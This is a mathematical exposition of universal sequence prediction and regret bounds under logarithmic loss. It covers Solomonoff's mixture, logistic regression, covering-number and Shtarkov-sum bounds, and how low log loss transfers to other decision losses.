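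Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture over all such rules in 1964. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) defines it as follows. A source $\mu$ belongs to the class if some program, supplied with random bits, generates sequences with the probabilities of $\mu$. Let $K(\mu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program. The programs form a prefix code, so by Kraft's inequality the numbers $2^{-K(\mu)}$ add up to at most 1. Dividing them by their sum gives weights $w_\mu\ge2^{-K(\mu)}$, and the mixture is $\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$.

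The guarantee takes one line. Since $\xi(x)\ge w_\mu\,\mu(x)$ for every sequence $x$,

$$\sum_x\mu(x)\log_2\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}\;\le\;\log_2\frac1{w_\mu}\;\le\;K(\mu).$$

The total expected extra loss is at most the length of the shortest program for the true source, however long the sequence. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the forecaster loses at most 1,000 bits more than someone who knows the program.

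*Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2001) uses this guarantee to show that the expected sum of squared differences between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. For a 1,000-bit program this is at most 693, so the expected number of forecasts off by more than 0.1 is at most about 69,300.

A constant bound is consistent with Rissanen's lower bound for a coin of unknown bias, because his theorem holds except on a set of biases of vanishing volume. There are only countably many programs, so the biases a program can compute have zero volume. The constant bound is also consistent with the breakdown described earlier. A source that repeats a random block of $n$ bits usually needs a program of about $n$ bits, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for the first $n$ symbols.

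The value of $K(\mu)$ depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most the length of a translator between them. This length is the same for every source but can be large compared with a short file.

### Why no program can compute it

No program can compute the mixture's forecasts to arbitrary accuracy. If one could, a second program could run it and always output a symbol to which the mixture gives a probability below 0.51, since one always exists when there are two possible symbols. The mixture would then lose at least 0.97 bits on every symbol, so its total loss would grow without limit. But its total loss on that sequence can't exceed the length of the second program, which is finite. The same argument applies to any predictor whose total loss is finite on every sequence that a program can print.

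The difficulty is deciding which programs to include. A program that has printed nothing for an hour may be about to print the next symbol or may run forever without printing it, and no general method can determine which. Solomonoff's usual construction also includes programs that may stop printing. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) explains that the result is computable only in the limit. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimates converge, but it can't calculate how close they are.

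Li and Teng asked how much of the guarantee still holds when a predictor only approximates the mixture. They assume that the predictor's expected loss is within $\eta$ bits of the mixture's when the mixture itself generates the data. The extra squared error, averaged over sources with the weights $w_\mu$, is then only of order $\eta$. For a single source it can be of order $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$, and they prove that it reaches this order for infinitely many sources.

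The proof makes the forecasts worse after an opening string that is unlikely under the mixture. Suppose the mixture gives this string a probability of $2^{-20}$, while one source always starts with it and then continues in a fixed way. If we replace the first 10,485 forecasts after the string with 1/2, the expected loss under the mixture rises by at most 0.01 bits. But the altered predictor loses 10,485 bits on that source. Li and Teng apply this to neural networks trained on data from many sources, which can have a low average loss but still forecast very poorly on a rare source.

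### Guarantee, speed and computing cost

| Method | Competes with | Extra loss | Work per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context tree weighting, depth $D$ | Every tree source with contexts of at most $D$ symbols | At most $\Gamma(S)+\lvert S\rvert(\tfrac12\log_2(n/\lvert S\rvert)+1)$ bits | Updates $D+1$ nodes |
| Lempel-Ziv parsing | Every finite-state predictor, in the limit | Order $(\log\log n)/\log n$ per symbol against a Markov source of fixed order | One step in a tree |
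| Solomonoff's mixture | Every source that a program can generate | At most $K(\mu)$ bits in total | Not computable |

Context tree weighting works much better in practice than the Lempel-Ziv predictor when the memory is short. On 9,870 zeros in a row, the Lempel-Ziv predictor makes 140 phrases and loses 808 bits, while context tree weighting loses at most 8.5. On Sagan and Weissman's sequence of growing phrases, the Lempel-Ziv predictor still loses 808 bits, but a context tree of fixed depth eventually loses about 1 bit per symbol.

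Lempel-Ziv parsing also needs very little computation. Sagan and Weissman built a tree from about 500 megabytes of news text in six minutes. They used such trees to sort emails, assigning each message to the class whose tree gave it the lower loss. After 14 seconds of training, this method identified spam with 98.1% accuracy.

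## Is exponential concavity enough for very large classes of predictors?

Exponential concavity is enough for finitely many experts, since a mixture of $N$ experts has regret at most $\ln N$ nats on every sequence. It is also enough for smooth classes with $d$ adjustable weights, where the regret grows like $d\ln n$, as long as the forecaster averages the experts' forecasts rather than their weights. Richer classes, such as all smooth functions of a patient's test results, can't be described by finitely many weights. The forecaster must first choose finitely many experts to approximate the class, and exponential concavity does not limit the loss this approximation adds. The regret against such classes usually grows like a power of $n$.

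### Logistic regression

Suppose each round begins with features, a list $x$ of $d$ numbers such as test results, and the forecaster then predicts a binary outcome. In logistic regression, each expert has a list of weights $w$ and gives the outcome 1 the probability

$$\sigma(w\cdot x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}.$$

The weighted sum $z=w\cdot x$ is the log odds of a 1. If the feature vector $x$ has length at most 1 and the weight vector $w$ has length at most $B$, then $z$ lies between $-B$ and $B$.

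Logarithmic loss has an exponential-concavity constant of 1 as a function of the forecast, but not as a function of $z$. When a 1 occurs, the loss is $f(z)=\ln(1+e^{-z})$, and the derivative test gives

$$\frac{f''(z)}{f'(z)^2}=e^{z}.$$

The constant is the smallest value of this ratio, $e^{-B}$, which is about 1/22,000 for $B=10$. Where an expert is confident and wrong, the loss is almost a straight line in $z$, so averaging weights there gains almost nothing. If two experts have $z=-10$ and $z=-6$ and a 1 occurs, they lose 10.00 and 6.00 nats. Averaging their weights gives $z=-8$ and a loss of 8.00 nats, but averaging their probabilities gives a loss of only 6.68 nats.

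The small constant weakens the guarantees of methods that choose a weight vector. The online Newton step has a regret bound of order $d\,e^B\ln n$, while gradient descent, which moves the weights a little after each round, has one of order $B\sqrt n$. Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014), in *Logistic Regression*, proved a lower bound for a forecaster who must choose her weights before she sees the features. For $n$ up to order $e^B$, her worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt{Bn}$ with two or more features and $B^{2/3}n^{1/3}$ with one, whatever method she uses. For much longer sequences, the online Newton step's logarithmic bound is smaller than gradient descent's bound.

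The proof uses two random sources that differ only slightly in how often certain examples appear. Near the best weights, the expected loss is nearly linear, and it slopes in opposite directions under the two sources. A forecaster with low loss on both could therefore tell which source she faces. With two or more features, she needs about $B/\varepsilon^2$ examples to bring her excess loss per example below $\varepsilon$. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (2023) notes that the lower bound relies on misspecification, meaning that the logistic model did not generate the data.

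In another paper titled *Logistic Regression*, Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018) avoided the lower bound by letting the forecaster see the features first and state any probability she likes. She keeps a Bayesian distribution over all weight vectors and averages their forecasts. The average may not match the forecasts of any single weight vector, so learning theorists call such a forecaster improper. Her regret is of order $d\ln(Bn)$. Foster and colleagues point out that a 2005 analysis by Sham Kakade and Andrew Ng gives the same rate for binary outcomes, and they prove that the dependence on $\ln B$ is unavoidable for most large values of $B$.

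Wu, Heidari and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm*, improved the constant. Their argument considers all weight vectors within a distance of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ of the best one. On average, these lose only about $d/2$ nats more than the best over the whole sequence, and the mixture's remaining regret depends on the share of the prior that they hold. For logistic regression this gives

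$$\frac d2\ln\!\Big(\frac{B^2n}{2d}+2\Big)+\frac d2+\ln 2.$$

With 10 features, $B=10$ and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 60 nats. Ignoring constant factors, the lower bound for forecasters who must commit to weights is 316 nats, and the guarantee for gradient descent is 1,000. The leading term, $\frac d2\ln n$, is half a logarithm per parameter, as it is for sources without features. Wu and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for long sequences.

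That rate requires the logarithm of the forecast to have bounded curvature as a function of the weights. If we know only that the forecasts change at most in proportion to changes in the weights, the regret bound doubles to about $d\ln(n/d)$, and some classes reach it.

Averaging over all weight vectors takes polynomial time with random sampling, but Foster and colleagues say their algorithm is not practical. *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) describes a faster method. After seeing the features, the forecaster chooses the weights that minimise her past losses plus the losses for both possible next outcomes. A very confident forecast would make one of the two added losses large, so including them makes her forecasts more cautious.

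### Covering a class with finitely many experts

The 1-Lipschitz functions considered here map a single feature between 0 and 1 to a probability and have a slope of at most 1. No finite list of weights describes them all, but for any tolerance $\alpha$, we can choose finitely many of them as experts so that each function in the class is within $\alpha$ of some expert everywhere. Such a set of experts is called a cover. The logarithm of the size of the smallest cover is the metric entropy of the class, which measures the richness of the class, not the randomness of a source.

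For 1-Lipschitz functions of one feature, the metric entropy grows like $1/\alpha$. An expert can rise, fall or stay level on each of about $1/\alpha$ short intervals, so the number of experts is exponential in $1/\alpha$. With $p$ features, the number of small cells and the metric entropy both grow like $\alpha^{-p}$.

Requiring closeness at every possible feature value is often too strict. For example, linear functions of infinitely many features have no finite cover of this kind. A sequential cover only needs an expert that stays within $\alpha$ of the function on the features that actually arrive. This expert may use the earlier features and outcomes. From here on, metric entropy refers to sequential covers.

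The forecaster mixes the experts in the cover. Her regret against the whole class is at most the metric entropy plus the extra loss from replacing the best function with a nearby expert. With absolute loss, this replacement adds at most $\alpha$ per round. Logarithmic loss has no such limit. If the best function assigns probability 0.0001 to an outcome and the nearby expert assigns it 0, the expert's loss is infinite when that outcome occurs.

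Early work used truncation, which raises every forecast below some $\delta$ to $\delta$ and lowers every forecast above $1-\delta$ to $1-\delta$. Truncation adds at most about $\delta$ nats of loss per round. It also limits the slope of the loss to $1/\delta$, so an error of $\alpha$ in the forecast adds at most $\alpha/\delta$. The sum of these two bounds is smallest at $\delta=\sqrt\alpha$, where it is about $2\sqrt\alpha$ nats per round. For $\alpha=0.0001$, this is 0.02 nats, or 200 times $\alpha$.

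Wu and colleagues replace truncation with smoothing, which mixes a small uniform share into every forecast, as in the reply to Selten's objection. If $g$ is an expert's probability of a 1, the smoothed probability is

$$\tilde g=\frac{g+\alpha}{1+2\alpha}.$$

For a function value $f$ within $\alpha$ of $g$, we have $f\le g+\alpha=(1+2\alpha)\,\tilde g$, and in the same way $1-f\le(1+2\alpha)(1-\tilde g)$. Whichever outcome occurs, the smoothed expert loses at most $\ln(1+2\alpha)$ more than $f$, which is less than $2\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.0001$ this is 0.0002 nats. A Bayesian mixture of the smoothed experts therefore has a regret of at most

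$$2\alpha n+\ln N(\alpha),$$

where $N(\alpha)$ is the number of experts. Here the cover has to work for every feature sequence without knowing how nature chooses the features.

If $\ln N(\alpha)$ grows like $\alpha^{-p}$, the two terms balance at $\alpha=n^{-1/(p+1)}$, and the regret is of order

$$n^{p/(p+1)}.$$

When $\ln N(\alpha)$ is exactly $1/\alpha$, for example, the bound for a million rounds is 2,828 nats, or 0.003 per round.

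*Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) also mixes over a finite cover, but to forecast a continuous quantity. The comparison class consists of monotone densities, and the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{n\ln n}$.

### Self-concordance

Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2020), in *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance*, had reached the rate $n^{p/(p+1)}$ two years earlier by a different route. A function $F$ of one variable is self-concordant if

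$$|F'''|\le 2\,(F'')^{3/2}.$$

This condition limits how fast the curvature can change relative to its own size. For $F(q)=-\ln q$, the second derivative is $1/q^2$ and the third is $-2/q^3$, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. Near $q=0$ the loss is very steep, but its curvature is also very large, and the proof uses this to offset the steepness.

The proof reverses the order of play. In each round, nature first announces the probability $u$ that it will produce a 1, and the forecaster's best reply is to state $u$. A minimax theorem shows that this reversal does not change the value of the game. Replacing a function in the class with a nearby expert then adds at most $2\alpha$ times the slope of the loss in each round. The slope is $1/u$ with probability $u$ and $1/(1-u)$ with probability $1-u$, so its average is 2, even when $u$ is tiny. Over $n$ rounds, the replacement therefore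 adds at most $4\alpha n$. The bound also includes the metric entropy multiplied by about 3.2.

Unlike the smoothed-mixture argument, the proof does not supply a predictor. Its bound improved on the best earlier ones for all $p > 1$, lowering the rate at $p=2$ from $n^{3/4}$ to $n^{2/3}$.

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that no forecaster can guarantee a better rate for 1-Lipschitz functions of $p$ features. They divide the feature space into cells of width $4\varepsilon$ and let the probability of a 1 at each cell's centre be either $\varepsilon$ or $4\varepsilon$. There are about $\varepsilon^{-p}$ cells, and it takes about $1/\varepsilon$ examples in a cell to tell the two probabilities apart. After $n=\varepsilon^{-(p+1)}$ examples, the forecaster is still unsure about many cells, and each example has added about $\varepsilon$ to her regret, so her total regret is about $n\varepsilon=n^{p/(p+1)}$.

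This lower bound depends on probabilities near zero. Near 1/2, an error of $\varepsilon$ adds only about $\varepsilon^2$ to the expected loss, and the same calculation gives $n^{p/(p+2)}$. The examples in the proof are also independent draws from a source in the class, so for these functions an adversary makes the problem harder by at most a constant factor.

### Same metric entropy, different regret

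Let the feature vector $x$ and weight vector $w$ have length at most 1 in a space with at least $n$ dimensions. Predictors in the first class forecast $(1+w\cdot x)/2$, and those in the second forecast $|w\cdot x|$. Both classes have metric entropy of order $\alpha^{-2}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the general regret bound is about $n^{2/3}$ for each. But Alexander Rakhlin and Karthik Sridharan had found an algorithm for the first class with regret of order $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors.

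The second class really does need $n^{2/3}$, as Wu and colleagues showed with the Shtarkov sum. Let the features point in a new direction in each round, so that the weights can set each forecast separately, provided the squares of the forecasts add up to at most 1. Consider the outcome sequences with exactly $k$ ones. For each of them, some expert gives probability $1/\sqrt k$ to a 1 in those $k$ rounds and 0 in all others, so it gives the sequence probability $k^{-k/2}$. There are at least $(n/k)^k$ such sequences, and the Shtarkov sum is therefore at least

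$$\Big(\frac{n}{k^{3/2}}\Big)^k.$$

At $k=n^{2/3}/e$, the logarithm is $1.5k$, or $0.55\,n^{2/3}$, which is about 5,500 nats for a million rounds. When the features are at right angles to their weights, experts in the first class forecast 1/2 and experts in the second forecast 0. Metric entropy does not reflect this difference because an error of $\alpha$ counts the same at every probability.

### An exact formula when an adversary chooses the features

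Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts*, found an exact formula for the minimax regret of any class. Let $\mathbf x$ be a plan that chooses each round's features from the outcomes so far, and let $P_f(y\mid\mathbf x)$ be the probability that expert $f$ gives to the outcome sequence $y$ under this plan. The minimax regret is the largest value, over all plans, of

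$$\ln\sum_y\max_f P_f(y\mid\mathbf x).$$

The sum inside the logarithm is the contextual Shtarkov sum. If the forecaster knows all the features in advance, nature's choice of features cannot depend on the outcomes.

Threshold experts show how much it matters whether the forecaster knows the features in advance. Each expert has a threshold between 0 and 1, and predicts 1 with certainty when the feature is above it and 0 with certainty otherwise. If the forecaster knows 100 different feature values in advance, the experts produce only 101 outcome sequences, and her regret is $\log_2 101 \approx 6.66$ bits. But if an adversary chooses the features one at a time, it can always place the next one in the middle of the interval where the threshold could still lie. Each of the $2^{100}$ possible outcome sequences then has an expert that predicts it perfectly, and the regret is 100 bits.

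The optimal predictor gives each possible outcome a probability proportional to the largest contextual Shtarkov sum that nature can still reach after it. These probabilities are usually far too slow to compute, but Liu and colleagues used the formula to prove in a few lines that the regret is at most $n\ln(1+2\alpha)$ plus the metric entropy, which improves on both earlier bounds. They also proved that the regret for the forecasts $(1+w\cdot x)/2$ is at least $\sqrt n/4$, so Rakhlin and Sridharan's algorithm is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

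### Measuring distance by square roots

Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025), in *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy*, changed the distance used in a cover. They compare the square roots of the probabilities of both outcomes. The step from 0.01 to 0.02 then has size 0.041, while the step from 0.50 to 0.51 has size 0.007. This distance is closely related to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

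Suppose the metric entropy under this distance grows like $\alpha^{-s}$. If $s$ is at most 2, the minimax regret is of order

$$n^{s/(s+2)}$$

up to logarithmic factors, with a matching lower bound for every such class. The forecasts $(1+w\cdot x)/2$ have $s=2$, which gives the correct rate of $\sqrt n$.

If $s$ is above 2, the upper bound on the regret is $n^{(s-1)/s}$, but $s$ alone no longer determines the regret. Some classes whose forecasts all lie between 7/16 and 9/16 reach this bound. The 1-Lipschitz functions of two features have $s=4$, which gives an upper bound of $n^{3/4}$, but the older method shows that their actual rate is $n^{2/3}$.

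The new distance also fails for renewal processes, in which the gaps between successive 1s are independent draws from an unknown distribution. Imre Csiszár and Paul Shields showed in 1996 that the regret for this class is of order $\sqrt n$, but Jia and colleagues found that its metric entropy under their distance is at least of order $n$.

| Comparison class, with features chosen by an adversary | Minimax regret, up to constant and logarithmic factors |
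|---|---|
| $N$ experts | At most $\ln N$, which some classes reach |
| Logistic regression with $d$ weights, for long sequences | $d\ln n$ |
| 1-Lipschitz functions of one feature | $n^{1/2}$ |
| 1-Lipschitz functions of two features | $n^{2/3}$ |
| $(1+w\cdot x)/2$ in at least $n$ dimensions | $n^{1/2}$ |
| $\lvert w\cdot x\rvert$ in at least $n$ dimensions | $n^{2/3}$ |
| Thresholds | $n$ |

### Infinitely many weights of shrinking size

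Some classes have infinitely many weights but much lower regret than these power laws suggest. *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (Aggarwal, 2026) studies a source whose log odds are a weighted sum of all past inputs, which are independent random signs, $+1$ or $-1$. The weight of the input $j$ steps back is unknown, but its size is at most a known number $r_j$, and the $r_j$ add up to at most $B$. The benchmark is the true source, so the relevant quantity is the redundancy.

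The smallest worst-case redundancy over $n$ rounds is at most half of

$$\Gamma=\sum_{j=1}^n\ln\!\big(1+(n-j+1)\,r_j^2\big),$$

and at least a constant times $\Gamma/\max(1,B^2)$. The upper and lower bounds therefore match up to a factor that depends only on $B$, although the constant in the lower bound is small, about 0.007. The number $n-j+1$ counts the rounds in which the input $j$ steps back affects the outcome. A weight with a wide range adds about half a logarithm, as an ordinary parameter does. A weight too small to estimate from the data adds very little, about as much as the forecaster would lose by ignoring it.

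If the limits fall exponentially, as in $r_j=e^{-j}$, the redundancy grows like $(\ln n)^2$ and is at most 21 nats over a million rounds. If they fall like $1/j^2$, it grows like $n^{1/4}$ and is at most 65 nats over a million rounds. A mixture that gives each weight a separate Gaussian prior with standard deviation $r_j$ achieves the upper bound. An online Newton step with inputs scaled by $r_j$ runs in polynomial time and has the same order of regret for fixed $B$.

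### When features arrive at random

The adversary who forced a regret of 100 bits with thresholds had to place each feature exactly. In *Tight Stochastic Sequential Covers for General VC Classes with Unknown i.i.d. Features*, Wu and Szpankowski (2026) instead draw the features independently from a distribution that the forecaster does not know. The outcomes remain arbitrary and may even depend on future features. Each expert divides the possible features into two groups and predicts with one fixed probability in each. If $d$ is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the divisions, the expected worst-case regret is of order $(d+1)\ln n$, compared with the best earlier bound of $(d+1)(\ln n)^2$. No method can improve the new bound's dependence on $n$ for all such classes.

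The cover consists of rules that guess the group of each feature as it arrives. Earlier constructions split the rules equally whenever both groups were possible, while the new one gives more of them to the group that leaves more divisions open. Suppose at most one of 100 different features belongs to the second group. An equal split gives a share of $2^{-100}$ to the case where none does, for a logarithmic loss of 69 nats. The uneven split gives this case a share of 1/1,751, for a loss of 7.5 nats.

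*Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (Liu and Roy, 2026) considers an adversary between these two extremes. In each round the adversary picks a feature distribution whose density is at most $1/\sigma$ times that of a fixed base distribution unknown to the forecaster. At $\sigma=1$ the features are independent draws from the base distribution, and as $\sigma$ approaches 0 the adversary becomes unrestricted. An unknown member of the class generates the outcomes. The forecaster repeatedly builds a cover of the class from the features she has seen, then smooths and mixes the forecasts of the predictors in the cover.

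Up to logarithmic factors, her regret is at most $\sqrt{n\ln N/\sigma}$ for $N$ experts and $\sqrt{dn/\sigma}$ for classes whose metric entropy grows like $d\ln(1/\alpha)$. If it grows like $\alpha^{-s}$ in Hellinger distance, with $s$ at most 2, the bound is

$$\Big(\frac n\sigma\Big)^{(s+1)/(s+2)}.$$

These covers only have to work on fixed lists of features, so they can be much smaller than sequential covers. The first bound is not new, since an ordinary mixture already guarantees $\ln N$. For some natural infinite classes, Liu and Roy prove a lower bound that essentially matches their upper bounds. In 2023, Alankrita Bhatt, Nika Haghtalab and Abhishek Shetty showed that faster rates are possible when the forecaster knows the base distribution. Faster rates are also possible without that knowledge when $\sigma=1$, where the regret is of order $n^{s/(s+2)}$ up to logarithmic factors. The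 higher regret therefore arises when the adversary can change the feature distribution from round to round and the forecaster does not know the base distribution.

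## Does low logarithmic loss guarantee good decisions under other losses?

People who use a forecast usually have their own loss, such as the discomfort of getting wet or the number of wrong guesses. If a source generates the data and the forecaster has low redundancy, the extra loss from acting on her forecasts is small for every bounded loss. The reverse does not hold, since forecasts with high or even infinite logarithmic loss can still lead to excellent decisions. On arbitrary sequences, the guarantee fails for some losses, including the number of wrong guesses, and the decision-maker then has to randomise.

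### From redundancy to any bounded loss

Suppose a decision-maker chooses an action $b$ before each symbol and loses $\ell(b,x)$ when $x$ occurs, where $\ell$ lies between 0 and $L$. She does not know the source, so she takes a universal forecast $q$ and chooses the action $b_q$ with the smallest expected loss under $q$. Someone who knows the true probabilities $p$ chooses $b_p$ instead. Her expected extra loss is

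$$\sum_x p(x)\big[\ell(b_q,x)-\ell(b_p,x)\big]\;\le\;\sum_x \big(p(x)-q(x)\big)\big[\ell(b_q,x)-\ell(b_p,x)\big]\;\le\;L\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|.$$

The first step subtracts the bracket's average under $q$, which is never positive because $b_q$ is the best action under $q$. The second step holds because the bracket lies between $-L$ and $L$.

Pinsker's inequality then brings in the divergence, measured in nats:

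$$\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|\le\sqrt{2D(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The expected divergences of the $n$ rounds add up to the redundancy, and an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. If $R$ is the redundancy per symbol in nats, the expected extra loss per round is therefore at most

$$L\sqrt{2R}.$$

Merhav and Feder concluded from this bound that a universal predictor for logarithmic loss gives a universal predictor for every bounded loss. The same holds for weakly universal predictors.

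Over 10,000 tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule, which adds one half to each count, has a redundancy of at most 7.64 bits, or 5.30 nats. $R$ is therefore at most about 0.00053 nats per toss, and the extra loss per toss is at most 3.3% of the maximum loss. Someone who uses the rule to guess each toss makes, on average, at most 326 more errors than someone who knows the bias.

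The bound can be almost exact in a single round. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.45, but the forecast gives heads a probability just above 0.5. The decision-maker guesses heads and is wrong 55% of the time, instead of the 45% from guessing tails, for an extra loss of 0.1. The divergence is 0.0050 nats, so the bound is 0.1001. Frey and colleagues state the bound with a constant half as large, which this example shows is too small.

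Frey and colleagues also bound the extra loss on a single run, where bad luck matters. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the extra loss per round is below

$$2L\sqrt{\frac R\delta}+2L\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For the coin rule and $\delta=0.05$, this is 26% of the maximum loss. They proved that the dependence on $\delta$ cannot be much better without further assumptions. In their example, the extra loss is usually zero but has a small chance of being close to the maximum in almost every round.

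### When the bound is loose

The extra loss is much smaller when the best action is clear. Suppose the decision-maker guesses tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. The Krichevsky-Trofimov forecast favours the side that has come up more often, so she guesses that side, and guesses at random when the counts are tied. She rarely guesses tails after the first few tosses. Treating the lead as a random walk gives an expected total of 0.625 extra errors, however long the sequence, compared with the bound of 326 for 10,000 tosses. The expected total is 25 for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51.

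Merhav and Feder point out that good linear predictors have an extra squared error per symbol of order $(\ln n)/n$, while the transfer bound guarantees only order $\sqrt{(\ln n)/n}$.

Hutter found a sharper general bound for mixtures over a countable class of sources. The mixture's extra total loss grows at most like the square root of the informed predictor's total loss, and stays bounded if that loss is bounded. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives a similar bound for the number of errors.

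The bounded case is easy to see when the source is deterministic, so an informed predictor never errs. If a forecaster guesses the symbol she thinks most likely and is wrong, she gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so her logarithmic loss on it is at least one bit. Her number of errors is therefore at most her total logarithmic loss in bits. If a 1,000-bit program prints the sequence, Solomonoff's mixture loses at most 1,000 bits and so makes at most 1,000 errors, even if the sequence is infinite.

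### Can other losses be easier to learn?

Merhav and Feder also proved a partial converse for losses that depend only on the difference between the guess and the outcome. Their proof turns each guess into a probability forecast. Under squared error, for example, a guess $b$ becomes a bell curve centred on $b$. If the guesses were too accurate, the logarithmic loss of these forecasts would fall below Rissanen's lower bound.

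Take a source with $k$ unknown coefficients and Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$. A forecaster who uses bell curves of variance $\sigma^2$ has an average loss of

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{2\sigma^2}$$

nats per symbol. For nearly all coefficients, this must exceed the entropy, $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, by about $(k\ln n)/(2n)$. The mean squared error is therefore at least about

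$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{k\ln n}{n}\Big).$$

With two coefficients and 10,000 symbols, this is 0.18% above the noise. Predictors achieve this rate for autoregressive sources, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise.

The converse needs such a match between the loss and the noise, and it gives nothing useful for coins when the loss counts errors. Someone who knows a coin's bias has only two sensible strategies, always guessing heads or always guessing tails. A predictor that always guesses heads therefore makes no more errors on average than someone who knows the bias, for every coin that favors heads, which is half of all coins. Under logarithmic loss, almost every bias needs its own forecast, so no predictor can do so well on so many coins.

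### Smooth losses

The square root in the transfer bound disappears for many smooth losses. Let $G(p)$ again be the expected loss of a forecaster who states the true probability $p$ of a 1, and let $w(u)=-G''(u)$. The tangent formula for proper losses gives the extra expected loss from stating $q$ as

$$\left|\int_p^q |u-p|\,w(u)\,du\right|.$$

For logarithmic loss in nats, $w(u)=1/(u(1-u))$ and the integral is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$. Any other loss with $w(u)\le C/(u(1-u))$ for every $u$ therefore has an extra expected loss of at most $C\,D(p\,\|\,q)$.

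Painsky and Wornell proved that such a constant exists for every loss on two outcomes that is strictly proper, convex in the forecast and three times continuously differentiable. They also assume that a certain and correct forecast loses nothing, along with a mild condition on forecasts near 0 and 1. The constant is

$$C=-\tfrac12\,G''\!\left(\tfrac12\right).$$

Because the loss is convex, $w(\tfrac12)$ is enough to bound $u(1-u)w(u)$ for every $u$. When a 1 occurs, the slope of the loss is $-(1-u)w(u)$. Convexity means this slope never falls as $u$ increases, so $(1-u)w(u)$ never rises. For $u$ above 1/2 it is then at most $\tfrac12w(\tfrac12)$, and multiplying by $u$, which is at most 1, gives $u(1-u)w(u)\le\tfrac12w(\tfrac12)$. The same argument with the loss for a 0 covers $u$ below 1/2.

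The smallest constant that works is the largest value of $u(1-u)w(u)$. This is the reciprocal of the loss's mixability constant, which measures how well a forecaster can combine experts under that loss. For squared loss, the smallest constant is 1/2, half of what the general formula gives. Over 10,000 coin tosses, the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule's total extra squared loss is therefore at most 2.65, while the transfer bound is 326.

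Some condition like convexity is necessary. The boosting loss, a standard loss in machine learning, is $2\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ when a 0 occurs and the forecaster gave a 1 probability $q$, and it is not convex near $q=0$. If a 0 is certain and $q=0.0001$, the boosting loss is 0.02 but the divergence is only 0.0001 nats. Their ratio is 200 here and grows without limit as $q$ shrinks, so no constant multiple of the divergence bounds the boosting loss.

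With more than two outcomes, Painsky and Wornell prove a similar bound for losses whose divergence is a sum of terms, one for each outcome. For the Brier loss, their constant is 2, while an inequality that Hutter uses gives 1.

According to Painsky and Wornell, this generality comes with slower convergence. Logarithmic loss can bound the other losses only if its excess shrinks no faster than theirs, up to a constant. For example, when a 0 is certain, lowering the forecast probability of a 1 from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the excess squared loss by a factor of 100, from 0.0001 to 0.000001, but cuts the divergence by a factor of only about 10, from about 0.01 to about 0.001 nats.

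Forecasts that do well under other losses can still have infinite logarithmic loss. Painsky and Wornell examined 33,134 Australian rain forecasts from three days in April 2016. The Bureau of Meteorology had sometimes forecast a zero chance of rain and it then rained, which made the logarithmic loss infinite. Painsky and Wornell refitted the forecasts by logistic regression, choosing the two parameters that minimised logarithmic loss on data from January.

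| Forecasts | Errors, with rain predicted from 35% | Squared loss | Logarithmic loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.98% | 0.0676 | infinite |
| Refitted | 9.01% | 0.0675 | 0.234 |

The refitted forecasts have a finite logarithmic loss and almost the same error rate and squared loss. But it rained in only 9% of cases, so a forecaster who never predicted rain would also have had an error rate of about 9%.

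### Optimal under one loss but not another

Vovk compared losses on individual sequences of binary outcomes, without assuming a source. For each mixable loss, his benchmark was the total loss of an ideal predictor with unlimited computing time. A prediction algorithm is optimal for an infinite sequence if its total loss never exceeds this benchmark by more than some fixed amount.

He proved that an algorithm that is optimal for a sequence under logarithmic loss is also optimal for it under every computable, proper, mixable loss. If the algorithm's excess over the benchmark is $d$ nats under logarithmic loss, its excess under a loss with mixability constant $\eta$ is at most

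$$\frac{d+c}{\eta},$$

where $c$ depends on the loss but not on the algorithm or the sequence.

Low squared or spherical loss does not guarantee low logarithmic loss. Suppose every outcome is zero and, from the second round on, the forecaster gives a 1 probability $t^{-0.6}$ in round $t$. Her squared loss in that round is $t^{-1.2}$, and these losses sum to about 4.59 over infinitely many rounds. The Brier loss, which counts both outcomes, is twice as large, so its total is also finite. But her logarithmic loss in round $t$ is $-\ln(1-t^{-0.6})$, which is slightly more than $t^{-0.6}$, so her total over $n$ rounds grows like $2.5\,n^{0.4}$.

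| Rounds | Last forecast of a 1 | Total squared loss | Total logarithmic loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 3.34 | 38.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 4.28 | 628 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000004 | 4.51 | 9,952 |

A predictor that quickly becomes certain that the outcomes will be zeros has a finite total under both losses. The two predictors' total squared losses differ by at most a constant, because squared loss is nearly flat close to a correct and certain forecast, while logarithmic loss still has a slope of 1 there. In Vovk's examples of this kind, the extra logarithmic loss can grow almost as fast as $\sqrt n$.

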